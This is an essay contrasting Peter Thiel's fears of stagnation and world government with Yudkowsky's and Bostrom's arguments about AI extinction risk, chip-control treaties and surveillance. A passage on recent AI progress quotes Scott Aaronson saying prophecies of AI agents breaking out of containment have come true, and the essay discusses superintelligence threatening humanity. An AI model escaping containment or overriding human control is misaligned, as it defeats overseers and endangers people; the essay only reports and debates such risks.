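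The two sides can draw opposite conclusions from the same technology. Suppose an AI system can do ten years of medical research in one. Someone who fears stagnation thinks of the patients who will die if the system arrives late. Yudkowsky would point out that the same system could probably also do ten years of AI research in one, and that its successors might be beyond control before anyone had learned how to give them good goals. He thinks a late cure still saves everyone who falls ill afterwards, but humanity gets only one attempt at its first superintelligence. When Thiel accepted an award from the publisher Axel Springer in Berlin in September 2026, he said that the greatest danger to civilisation was stagnation, not runaway innovation, as Junge Freiheit's *Peter Thiel* reports.

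### "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom had tried to weigh speed against safety long before either man gave these speeches. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with a calculation that seems to favor speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ at once. Humanity therefore loses more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster. If people lived as simulations on enormous computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

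A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of well-being, might conclude that nothing matters more than speed. Bostrom concluded the opposite. Suppose that a settled universe would last *T* years and produce the same value each year, and that humanity's chance of getting there is *p*. The expected value of the future is then *p* × *T* years' worth. A delay of *d* years costs *p* × *d*, while raising the chance of success by one percentage point gains 0.01 × *T*. The two are equal when

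*d* = 0.01 × *T* / *p*

If *T* is a billion years and *p* is close to 1, the acceptable delay *d* is 10 million years, and a lower *p* makes it longer. Equivalently, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by more than one in a billion. Galaxies last for billions of years and nobody is proposing a delay of more than a few decades, so a utilitarian of this kind would put safety ahead of speed.

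Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the value lost when technological development is delayed. His argument became so influential that the phrase changed meaning. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, writers now usually use it for the value lost through extinction.

Thiel does not seem to have answered the paper, but his other statements suggest where he would object. The formula treats a delay as temporary: the future starts *d* years late and then proceeds as before. Thiel thinks the delay in nuclear power never ended. If a pause in AI lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point but had a 1 percent chance of becoming permanent, the gain and the loss would roughly cancel out. Bostrom's framework has room for this objection because he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. The two men would then be arguing about how often societies restart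 what they have stopped. The evidence from nuclear power is mixed, since France built most of its reactors after the American industry had begun to stall, and China is building many now. But a worldwide ban on superintelligence, unlike one country's caution, would be designed to bind every country.

Thiel would also doubt that anyone can estimate the risk. Bostrom's conclusion looks robust because it needs only a tiny effect on the chance of survival, but it still depends on knowing whether that effect is positive or negative. A pause might give researchers time to solve the alignment problem, or it might let a more reckless country take the lead. Multiplying by a billion years magnifies a mistake about the direction as much as a correct answer. Rationalists reply that anyone who goes ahead without estimating the risk is still betting that it is acceptable.

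The deepest disagreement is probably about whose lives count. Bostrom showed that his conclusion changes if people's duties are mainly to those who already exist. On this "person-affecting" view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone now alive, and the trillions who would never be born do not add to the loss. People now alive might live extremely long lives if technology stopped ageing soon enough, and Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 percent. Someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the certainty that people will die of old age in the meantime.

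By a rough calculation, this shortens the acceptable delay for one percentage point of safety from 10 million years to about 16 months. The calculation assumes that advanced technology would end death from ageing and disease, so that a person who dies the year before it arrives loses as much as a person killed in a catastrophe. About 8 billion people are alive, and about 60 million die each year. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of those now alive on average, about as many as die in 16 months.

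Thiel has never said he holds the person-affecting view, but it fits his philanthropy, since he pledged more to research on ageing than he gave to MIRI. The view could also support Yudkowsky, though, who thinks that a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If waiting could lower that risk by 50 percentage points, even someone who cared only about people alive today should accept a delay of more than 60 years.

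### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

Rationalists do not generally want technology as a whole to slow down. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), one of Yudkowsky's main examples of a broken system was American medicine's failure to adopt a safer intravenous food, which regulators had not approved, for babies who could not digest milk. In 2022 Zvi Mowshowitz founded Balsa Research, a non-profit that campaigns against rules he thinks make shipping, housing and energy more expensive. Open Philanthropy paid for campaigns to build more homes in American cities, and in 2025 it announced a $120 million fund for economic growth and scientific progress. Much of the case for these projects resembles Thiel's own arguments.

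Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which he proposed in 2002, reconciles this enthusiasm with fear of AI. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect people from the dangerous ones. The order matters because a world that gets good vaccines before engineered viruses is safer than one that gets them afterwards, even if both worlds end up with the same technologies. For AI, the principle means finding out how to control a superintelligence before building one. Bostrom later added the "vulnerable world hypothesis", that some future discovery might make it easy for a few people to devastate civilisation.

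Thiel's dual-use problem is the main objection to the principle of differential development. If reactors and bombs depend on the same knowledge, a government cannot hold back the bomb without also holding back cheap electricity. The problem also arises in AI. Paul Christiano and other researchers developed a way of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make AI safer. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race. Supporters of differential development can answer that it only requires better odds, not a perfect separation of safe and dangerous technology. Enriching uranium to the level a bomb needs is a recognisable step that inspectors can look for, and training a frontier model takes an unusually large number of chips. Thiel doubts that a restriction on the chips would stay narrow.

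### The accelerationists

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded the web-browser company Netscape, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He wrote that technology and markets together keep producing more of everything people want, and that society should speed up this process as much as possible. He argued that slowing down AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called this a form of murder. He listed "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the ideas he considered enemies.

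Andreessen also listed some members of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, among his inspirations. The movement had started on social media the year before, and its name makes fun of effective altruism. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argued that the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that capture and use more energy, and that life, markets and AI are all part of this process. In its early writings, the movement expressed no special attachment to biological humans as the carriers of intelligence.

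The argument about preventable deaths is the person-affecting case for speed, without the risk that Bostrom weighed against it. It works if the risk from AI is negligible, which Andreessen believes and rationalists deny. Vitalik Buterin, the former Thiel Fellow, answered the manifesto in November 2023 with a compromise he called "d/acc". The "d" stands mainly for "defensive". Buterin proposed speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as better vaccines and more secure software. This is close to Bostrom's principle, but with more trust in inventors and less in governments.

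Journalists often put Thiel in the same camp as Andreessen. Gestión's *IA enfrenta resurgimiento de oposición al avance tecnológico* (2026), a Spanish version of a *Financial Times* column, says that Thiel's group of AI "accelerationists" now faces political resistance. The label fits his position on current policy. Seyfferth (2026), in *Peter Thiel lehnt jede KI-Pause ab*, reports that Thiel rejects any pause in AI and wants to develop it as fast as possible. This puts him at odds even with the people who run the leading AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, noted that Altman and Musk had both backed Amodei.

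But Thiel's reasons differ from Andreessen's. Andreessen believes in accelerating returns, the theory that technological progress naturally feeds on itself. Thiel thinks progress nearly stopped and could stop again. By the standards of *Zero to One*, someone who trusts the market to deliver a better future without saying what that future will contain is an indefinite optimist. Thiel also admires great state projects more than Andreessen does in the manifesto, and he takes the possibility of an apocalypse seriously.

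Thiel also doesn't share the accelerationists' affection for AI. The title of his 2025 interview with three young editors of The Spectator, *'I've been allergic to AI for a long time'*, is a quote from him. His remark to Rogan about becoming a Luddite makes sense only if he wants humans to be the ones who benefit from progress, a wish that an accelerationist who would welcome machine successors has no reason to share.

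### Has AI ended the stagnation?

In October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to many open problems in mathematics, including 90 of the 500 most important. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #189*, its system spent an average of three hours on each. The following month Anthropic's AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that the first computer-checkable version of the proof was 17.4 million lines long, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

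None of this refutes the stagnation thesis as Thiel states it, because mathematics belongs to the world of bits. Some mathematicians would also question how much of these results counts as progress. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), an essay that predates them, opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems by themselves. A proof millions of lines long can establish that a statement is true without anyone yet understanding why.

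The results count much more strongly against the pessimistic explanation of the stagnation. Thiel told the Salient that people excuse poor results by saying that science has become too hard and that it takes half a lifetime to reach the frontier of a subject such as string theory. An AI system does not need that long. If a shortage of ideas held back progress in energy and medicine, the new systems should soon speed it up. If regulation and fear of risk were the obstacle, there will be many good designs for reactors and drugs, but the physical world will change little. Thiel prefers the second explanation, which implies that AI will disappoint unless politics also changes.

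Thiel told Mathias Döpfner, Axel Springer's chief executive, in a September 2026 interview that he had changed his mind about the thesis "to some extent", according to *The AI Crisis, Europe's Decline & the Battle for America*, a summary of the interview. He still thought that progress in the world of atoms had slowed since the 1970s, but observed that people were now debating whether AI was advancing too fast. Adevărul reports that he also said AI might be "bigger than the internet" and could make the whole economy grow faster again.

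The economic evidence is still limited. The newspaper cites a 2026 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that found early signs consistent with a benefit from AI, including faster productivity growth in the United States. In the European Union, labour productivity growth recovered from 0.2 percent in 2024 to about 1.4 percent in 2025. The OECD treats the connection with AI as preliminary, and one better year after a very poor one could have many causes.

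In 2015, Thiel described something like the present situation to Cowen. He said the most natural hope was that information technology would spread into the world of atoms, and that the question would then be whether technology outpaced politics or the reverse. In 2026, he still worries more that politics will hold technology back.

People who worry about an intelligence explosion see the same results as a warning they had expected. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist who has long known the rationalists, recalled that sceptical computer scientists 20 years ago saw no need to panic until AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved the most famous problems in mathematics. He wrote that these "wild prophecies have come true" and complained that sceptics kept moving the test to whatever AI had not yet done. In the newsletter that reported the Riemann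 proof, Mowshowitz gave thanks that "we are not dead yet". Solving mathematical problems removes one reason for thinking that machines could never do the research needed to improve AI, but it does not prove that AI can keep improving itself, because each improvement may be harder than the last.

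## Which is the greater danger, uncontrolled technology or a world government that controls it?

Thiel fears a world government more, and Yudkowsky fears uncontrolled AI more. Each thinks the disaster he fears would be permanent. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think countries could stop dangerous AI with an arms-control treaty, while Thiel assumes that only a world state could do it. They also disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone, though Thiel does not seem to have given a number.

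### The urn of inventions

Both sides draw on an argument from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

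He gave the example of "easy nukes". Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. A government could not have kept the secret for long, because other scientists would have found it independently, and it could not have confiscated all the glass and batteries. Once millions of people could destroy a city, some of them would have done it. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that beforehand.

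The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The condition has three parts:

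- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

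Bostrom considered four remedies and found two of them weak. He ruled out stopping technology in general, but not holding back particularly dangerous research. Changing people's motives would do little against easily made nuclear weapons, since a few people whose motives hadn't changed could still destroy a great deal. The remaining two remedies were much better policing and much stronger global governance.

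Bostrom describes the policing in deliberately disturbing terms. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to AI systems, which alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculated that if this cost $140 per person a year, a government could monitor the whole world for less than 1 percent of global output.

Different black balls require different remedies, however. Policing helps against individuals, as with easy nukes. Global governance helps when a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something disastrous, and Bostrom put a race to build superintelligence in this category. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it was safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless. Bostrom thought it much less clear that domestic surveillance would help in such cases.

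Bostrom did not endorse a world government. He considered the hypothesis an open question but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false. He called the danger of black balls one reason for stronger policing and governance, and declined to judge whether it outweighed the reasons against them. He warned that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow experiments that could show people something better.

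Still, a libertarian would find plenty to worry about in the paper. Bostrom argued that governments might have to build the surveillance system before they knew of any black ball, because they might have only a few hours' warning. He called a system built and kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", and said the risk might be worth accepting.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares have made the choice that Bostrom left open and, at least for AI, favour international control. On the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Countries that signed it would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in their territory from making material progress towards it. An International Superintelligence Agency would check that they complied. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they know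 little about international law and that their numerical limits are guesses.

MIRI's technical governance team published a similar agreement in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe that the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that the political will does not yet exist. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later.

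Both drafts rely on controlling computer chips, which are much harder to copy and hide than software. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored site. MIRI's version would also require monitoring of training runs above 10²² arithmetic operations and ban those above 10²⁴. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵, over ten times the proposed limit.

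The limits on chips and on training reinforce each other. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed. At that rate, someone who stayed within the chip limit could reach the monitoring threshold in about a week, but would need two years to reach the threshold for prohibition. In practice, training runs don't use chips at full speed, so both would take longer.

The drafts also restrict research into methods that would let people build powerful AI with fewer chips. MIRI would still allow narrow uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

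If a country tried to build a superintelligence anyway, even one that had never signed, other countries could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or air strikes on the facilities. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making machines, and it could still face attack afterwards. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement could lead to war, but they think it probably would not, because leaders who understood the danger would want the ban for their own survival.

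### Antichrist or Armageddon?

Thiel argued against such control in an interview with Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution, recorded in October 2024. He began with two early 20th-century stories in which the Antichrist comes to rule the world, one by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the other by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. Thiel admires both but thinks they share a plot hole, which is that the Antichrist gives hypnotic speeches and everyone submits for no obvious reason.

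Thiel argued that the atomic bomb supplied the reason for a world government. Robinson played a clip from a 1946 film that gave viewers a choice between "one world or none". For Thiel, this is the old religious question, "Antichrist or Armageddon?", in secular language. He prefers the religious version because both of its options sound bad, which encourages people to look for a third. "One world or none" makes a world state sound like the only way to survive.

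He did not lay out his argument formally, but it comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who are frightened enough of a technological catastrophe will give power to whoever promises them "peace and safety". The phrase is from 1 Thessalonians 5:3, where sudden destruction follows it.
2. Only a world state could stop dangerous research everywhere.
3. A world state with that much power would be totalitarian.
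4. It would be nearly impossible to undo, because there would be nowhere to escape to and no outside power to oppose it.
5. People should therefore fear the world state more than the catastrophe it promises to prevent.

Thiel gave several reasons for the third and fourth premises. He agrees with the historian Lord Acton that absolute power corrupts absolutely. To stop people from programming a dangerous AI, he said, a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He also expects taxes to be very high in a world where nobody can move to a cheaper country, which he compared to "East Germany with no escape". He expects the Antichrist to be a great humanitarian and philanthropist, even an effective altruist, who would not look like a tyrant at first.

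Thiel told Robinson that people should worry about both Armageddon and the Antichrist, but "way more" about the Antichrist, because nobody is worried about it. He also suggested that the world state might fail to control AI, so that "the AI still goes mad" and Armageddon follows.

The argument from neglect resembles one that effective altruists often use. They look for problems that few other people are working on, because an extra dollar or hour does more good there. But neglect only shows where more attention would be useful. It isn't evidence that a danger is large, because small dangers can be badly neglected too.

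The people whom Thiel accuses of ignoring this danger were discussing it long before his lectures. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes permanent tyranny. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), to which Yudkowsky contributed, has a chapter on totalitarianism by the economist Bryan Caplan. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, and suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

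### The katechon

Thiel's hope of a third option rests partly on the katechon, a Greek word for something that restrains. In 2 Thessalonians 2:6–7, Paul writes that something is restraining the "man of lawlessness", whom Christians usually identify with the Antichrist, until the proper time. A theologian writing for the University of Southern California's Dornsife College points out that Paul never explains what the restrainer is. Many early Christians thought it was the Roman Empire.

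In the 20th century Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi party, turned the katechon into a political idea, a power that keeps history going by holding off chaos. According to Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon*, the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago. In Thiel's version, the katechon must be strong enough to prevent a world state without becoming one. He has called the United States the natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist, because the country best able to resist a world state is also best able to create one.

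Mulgrave (2026), in *Peter Thiel's katechon theology*, writes that Thiel treats technological progress as the enemy of tyranny, and lists balance-of-power politics and the arms race among his themes. On this view, competition between countries protects freedom because none of them can dominate the rest. Bostrom thinks this kind of competition could also lead a developer to launch an unsafe superintelligence.

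Other readers of Girard object to this use of the katechon. *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*, an essay in Genealogies of Modernity, argues that Girard's whole project was to use the Bible to expose violence, so a follower of his should not give a religious aura to states that keep order by force. Thiel could answer that he sees the danger, since he says America might become the Antichrist. But he gives no test for when a restrainer has gone too far.

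The katechon also brings Thiel closer to Bostrom than he acknowledges. Bostrom wrote that the world would be stable enough, for the purposes of his hypothesis, if one superpower could impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. The United States is the most obvious candidate. Thiel wants American power to prevent a world government, and the same power could enforce a ban on superintelligence without one.

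### The lectures and the essay

In September and October 2025, Thiel gave four lectures on the Antichrist at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco. They were private and sold out, according to Smith's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025). Recordings and transcripts soon reached several news organisations. The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to Thiel, says in *Peter Thiel says Antichrist 'Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.'* that Reuters, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* confirmed the transcripts were authentic.

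According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), Thiel said that the Antichrist of the 21st century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as legionnaires who "argue for world government to stop science". This is wrong about Bostrom, who declined to endorse a world government and considered a general halt to science an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky does want to stop some research, but through a treaty between governments.

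Thiel also described parts of the "Antichrist-like system" that he thinks already exist, including tax treaties, financial surveillance and international sanctions. He complained that it had become hard to hide one's money, and connected this with the passage in Revelation in which nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast. He refused to give his listeners a formula for resisting the Antichrist and told them to think for themselves.

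*Reason* found the lectures surprisingly, but not entirely, libertarian. Thiel praised the Cold War CIA for acting as a "rogue thing" outside the State Department, and said that anti-communists could do some pretty bad things because the communists were so much worse. Someone sufficiently afraid of AI could use the same reasoning to justify bad acts.

Thiel had already tried out the argument in a talk in Paris. Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* reports that he said the modern world was far too scared of its own technology and had become vulnerable to the Antichrist in trying to avoid Armageddon. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked* that by February 2026 Thiel was connecting the Antichrist with the "end of modernity".

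In March 2026, Thiel gave a four-day lecture series on the Antichrist in Rome, a few blocks from the Vatican. Some Italian politicians called his ideas scandalous, according to *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026). The Catholic universities first linked to the series later denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter. He has also lectured on the subject at the University of Innsbruck, where he failed to impress an audience of Catholic theologians, according to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern*, which draws on the Austrian magazine *Falter*.

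The Franciscan priest Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on technology, called Thiel a heretic in an essay that asked whether he should be burned at the stake. Patheos' *Peter Thiel's Political & Theological Vision* (2026) says it is unclear whether the question was a joke. A criticism by the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro, quoted in Yuin Labs' unsigned essay *Termites*, bears more directly on AI. He said that Thiel's theology turns any attempt to regulate AI, or to set up a global body to govern it, into preparation for the Antichrist's reign. If Spadaro is right, the theology leaves no way to distinguish good regulations from bad ones.

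In July 2026, Thiel replied to his Catholic critics with *The Pope and the Antichrist*, an essay he wrote with Sam Wolfe for the conservative religious magazine First Things. They argue that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times but hinted at this so discreetly that almost nobody noticed. They also suggest that Benedict saw a likeness to the Antichrist in Hans Küng, a liberal Catholic theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepted the claim about Benedict's beliefs, while the Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) replied that Thiel misunderstands Benedict.

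The essay mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that frighten young people, and adds little to the case against Yudkowsky. But it does show that Thiel's Antichrist need not be hostile to technology, since Küng was not known for opposing science. He shares with the "legionnaires" the promise of a peaceful and united world.

Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, defends him against the charge of eccentricity in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. Lonsdale argues that people should "consider the source", and cites Thiel's early bets on Facebook and Trump. The success of those bets is a reason to listen to Thiel, but it does not show that any of his four premises is true.

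### Does fear create a world state?

Thiel is right that frightened people accept more government. *Reason* compares his argument to *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew during wars and depressions and never fully shrank back. Thiel's example of the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, fits this pattern. Bostrom likewise thought that if terrorists destroyed a few great cities with easy nukes, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

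But these are examples of fear strengthening national governments. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that fear seldom persuades countries to merge or submit to a higher authority. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that they might be annihilated at any time, and Bostrom estimates that eliminating most nuclear weapons could have saved them more than $10 trillion. They still managed only limited disarmament. The world has so far survived without uniting, so "one world or none" turned out to be a false choice. Thiel can take this as evidence of a third option, but it also means that 80 years of talk about Armageddon has not brought the Antichrist to power.

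AI could be different if a disaster made the danger obvious. MIRI observes that political will is often missing until it suddenly appears, and that a crisis or a near miss might create it. Thiel would say that people make their worst bargains in a panic, which is a good argument for drafting the terms of a treaty beforehand, including the limits on its enforcers.

### Could a treaty work without a world state?

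The second premise is the weakest as a general claim. Countries have restricted nuclear, chemical and biological weapons through treaties and inspectors, without a world government. When they have used force to stop a weapons programme, they have done it themselves. The treaty draft cites the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

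The nuclear precedent also shows how much harder a ban on superintelligence would be. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and four of them (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) acquired them outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it. The world has survived these failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe that it would not survive even one with superintelligence. Their proposed treaty would have to work better than any arms-control agreement so far, and it would therefore cover countries that never signed and continue to bind those that leave.

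Someone in a small country might reasonably regard this as a world government for AI. How much power it would have depends on who makes the decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a council of 15 countries that would include the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and decide most matters by majority vote, so the United States could be outvoted. MIRI's council would initially have only two members, the United States and China, and would need both to agree. That makes tyranny over either of them unlikely, but it also lets each country block inspections of its own sites. MIRI tries to make up for this by having each country use its own intelligence services to watch the other.

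Thiel's advice on trade suggests how a sceptic might approach such a treaty. He told Robinson that countries should always send negotiators who do not believe in free trade, because believers neglect the details. By the same reasoning, people who distrust global governance should negotiate an AI treaty. They might well insist on a veto, an expiry date and a narrow definition of what the treaty bans.

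The most important practical question is how long chips will remain a bottleneck. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* that a ban today need not be much more invasive for ordinary people than controls on nuclear weapons, because advanced AI requires enormous numbers of specialised chips. They concede that if chips and methods keep improving, serious AI development may be possible on a laptop in ten years, which would bring Thiel's remark about monitoring every keystroke much closer to the truth.

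Thiel's fear of a surveillance state can therefore support an early treaty. The longer research continues, the more intrusive any later ban would have to be. If a catastrophe persuaded governments to stop AI, they would have to search homes instead of data centres. The best reply is that the treaty avoids this only by restricting research, and ideas are much harder to inspect than chips. Even according to the draft, some progress in AI methods may be impossible to stop. If so, the agency would have to keep lowering its limits and extending its reach.

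Rationalists disagree about this. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten argued that regulating chips need not be dystopian, and suggested that governments would be more likely to require phones and laptops to have chips that cannot train AI than to monitor everyone who uses these devices. A reader replied that this was what he was "especially scared of", because it would let someone else decide what he could do on his own computer. Others in the community accept that whoever controlled the world's supply of computing power would be extremely powerful, but think the danger depends on how the controls work.

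### Would control become total and permanent?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of totalitarianism by arguing that governments already regulate an enormous number of things, so banning one more technology would be "a drop in the bucket". They also point out that their treaty would forbid governments, as well as companies, to build superintelligence. This is a strong point, because a superintelligence under a government's control would be a far better instrument of tyranny than a chip inspectorate.

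Thiel can answer that government powers usually expand. Governments introduced much of today's financial surveillance to catch terrorists and money launderers, and he thinks it now makes it nearly impossible to escape taxation. The example supports his claim that controls spread, but it undermines the claim that they end in totalitarianism. The countries that run this system still hold elections and have a free press, and Thiel can publicly criticize it in most of them.

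Robin Hanson has some sympathy with Thiel's side of this argument, for reasons that don't depend on Revelation. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, Hanson (2018) doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable and stressed the disadvantages of relying too much on governance.

Critics say that Thiel is badly placed to warn about surveillance. Ross Douthat suggested to him that the Antichrist might find Palantir's technology useful, and Fortune (2026) noted that Thiel denounces the regulatory state but co-founded a surveillance company that depends on government contracts. His business ties don't make his argument wrong, but they point to a gap in it. The freedom tags that Bostrom imagined become affordable only because cameras, data storage and AI keep getting cheaper and better. If technology advances without restraint, governments will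 acquire the means of total surveillance with or without a treaty.

The fourth premise has some force. Outsiders have often helped to bring down tyrannies, by defeating them in war or by showing their subjects that people elsewhere live better, and a world state would have no outsiders. The treaty is less permanent than a world state would be. It has no expiry date, but members can amend it or leave, and they would keep their own armies and elections. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a delay of 80 years might well be enough.

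Extinction, however, is more final than any government. Even the worst dictators die, and people who live under a tyranny can hope to outlast it. A world state would be as bad as extinction only if it lasted more or less for ever, or were so cruel that people would be better off dead.

### Comparing the risks

A simple calculation shows which of these disagreements matter most. Let a good future be worth 1 and extinction 0, and let *v* be the value of a permanent tyranny. Suppose that a treaty would reduce the probability of extinction by *E* and raise the probability of permanent tyranny by *T*. The treaty is worth having if

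*E* > *T* × (1 − *v*)

First, suppose that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, so that *v* is 0 and the condition is just that *E* exceeds *T*. Suppose also that the treaty would cut the risk of extinction roughly in half and raise the risk of tyranny from 2 to 7 percent. The table shows the result for three levels of danger from AI. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Risk of extinction without a treaty | Total risk of disaster without a treaty | Total risk of disaster with a treaty |
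|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% + 2% = 6% | 2% + 7% = 9% |
| 20% | 20% + 2% = 22% | 10% + 7% = 17% |
| 95% | 95% + 2% = 97% | 50% + 7% = 57% |

Thiel is right in the first row and Yudkowsky is right in the other two. The two options are equally dangerous when the risk of extinction without a treaty is 10 percent, because the treaty halves that risk, a reduction of five percentage points, and raises the risk of tyranny by the same amount.

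The tipping point depends moderately on how bad the tyranny would be. If the tyranny were as much worse than extinction as extinction is worse than a good future (*v* = −1), the tipping point would rise from 10 to 20 percent. If life under it were half as good as a good future (*v* = 0.5), the tipping point would fall to 5 percent.

The second premise can make a much larger difference. If a narrow treaty could stop AI and would add only half a percentage point to the risk of tyranny, it would be worthwhile once the risk of extinction passed 1 percent. If stopping AI required a world state, and that added 30 points, the risk of extinction would have to be above 60 percent. Yudkowsky would still accept that trade-off, because he thinks extinction is almost certain without a halt, but most people who worry about AI would not.

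Thiel's argument therefore depends mainly on his claim that only a world state could stop the research, a claim he has defended less than his others. He told Robinson at length why a world state would be terrible, which few rationalists would dispute, but he has not explained why inspecting data centres would require one. But Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that the inspections could stay limited to data centres for as long as the ban lasted.

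## Are the rationalists part of the political right?

In the communities' own surveys, most rationalists and a larger majority of effective altruists place themselves left of centre. About a quarter of LessWrong users call themselves libertarians, and few are conservatives or neoreactionaries. Some people still suspect rationalists of being on the right because some early neoreactionaries came from the same blogs, rationalists were willing to debate them at length, and Thiel gave money to people in both groups.

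### What the surveys show

LessWrong users have surveyed themselves since May 2009, with gaps, according to the site's index, *Surveys*. In 2024, respondents chose the political label they identified with most, and the question included the caveat that no label can completely describe a person's views. The table gives the main answers in four surveys.

| LessWrong survey | People | Liberal | Social democrat | Libertarian | Conservative | Neoreactionary or reactionary |
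|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,503 | 27.7% | 38.9% | 25.2% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 165 | 27.3% | 16.4% | 33.9% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 493 | 32.3% | 22.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 258 | 36.4% | 17.8% | 27.5% | 5.0% | 1.2% |

When Scott Alexander, who ran the survey, renamed the "Socialist" option "Social Democratic" in 2014 but kept its description, about 8 percent of respondents switched to it from the liberal option. Liberals and social democrats are therefore best counted together. They made up 67 percent of respondents in 2014 and 54 percent in 2024. That drop is partly due to a longer list of options in 2024, when another 7 percent chose "Socialist" or "Green-party". Libertarians were the largest group only in *2022 Survey Results*, which had the fewest respondents of the four surveys.

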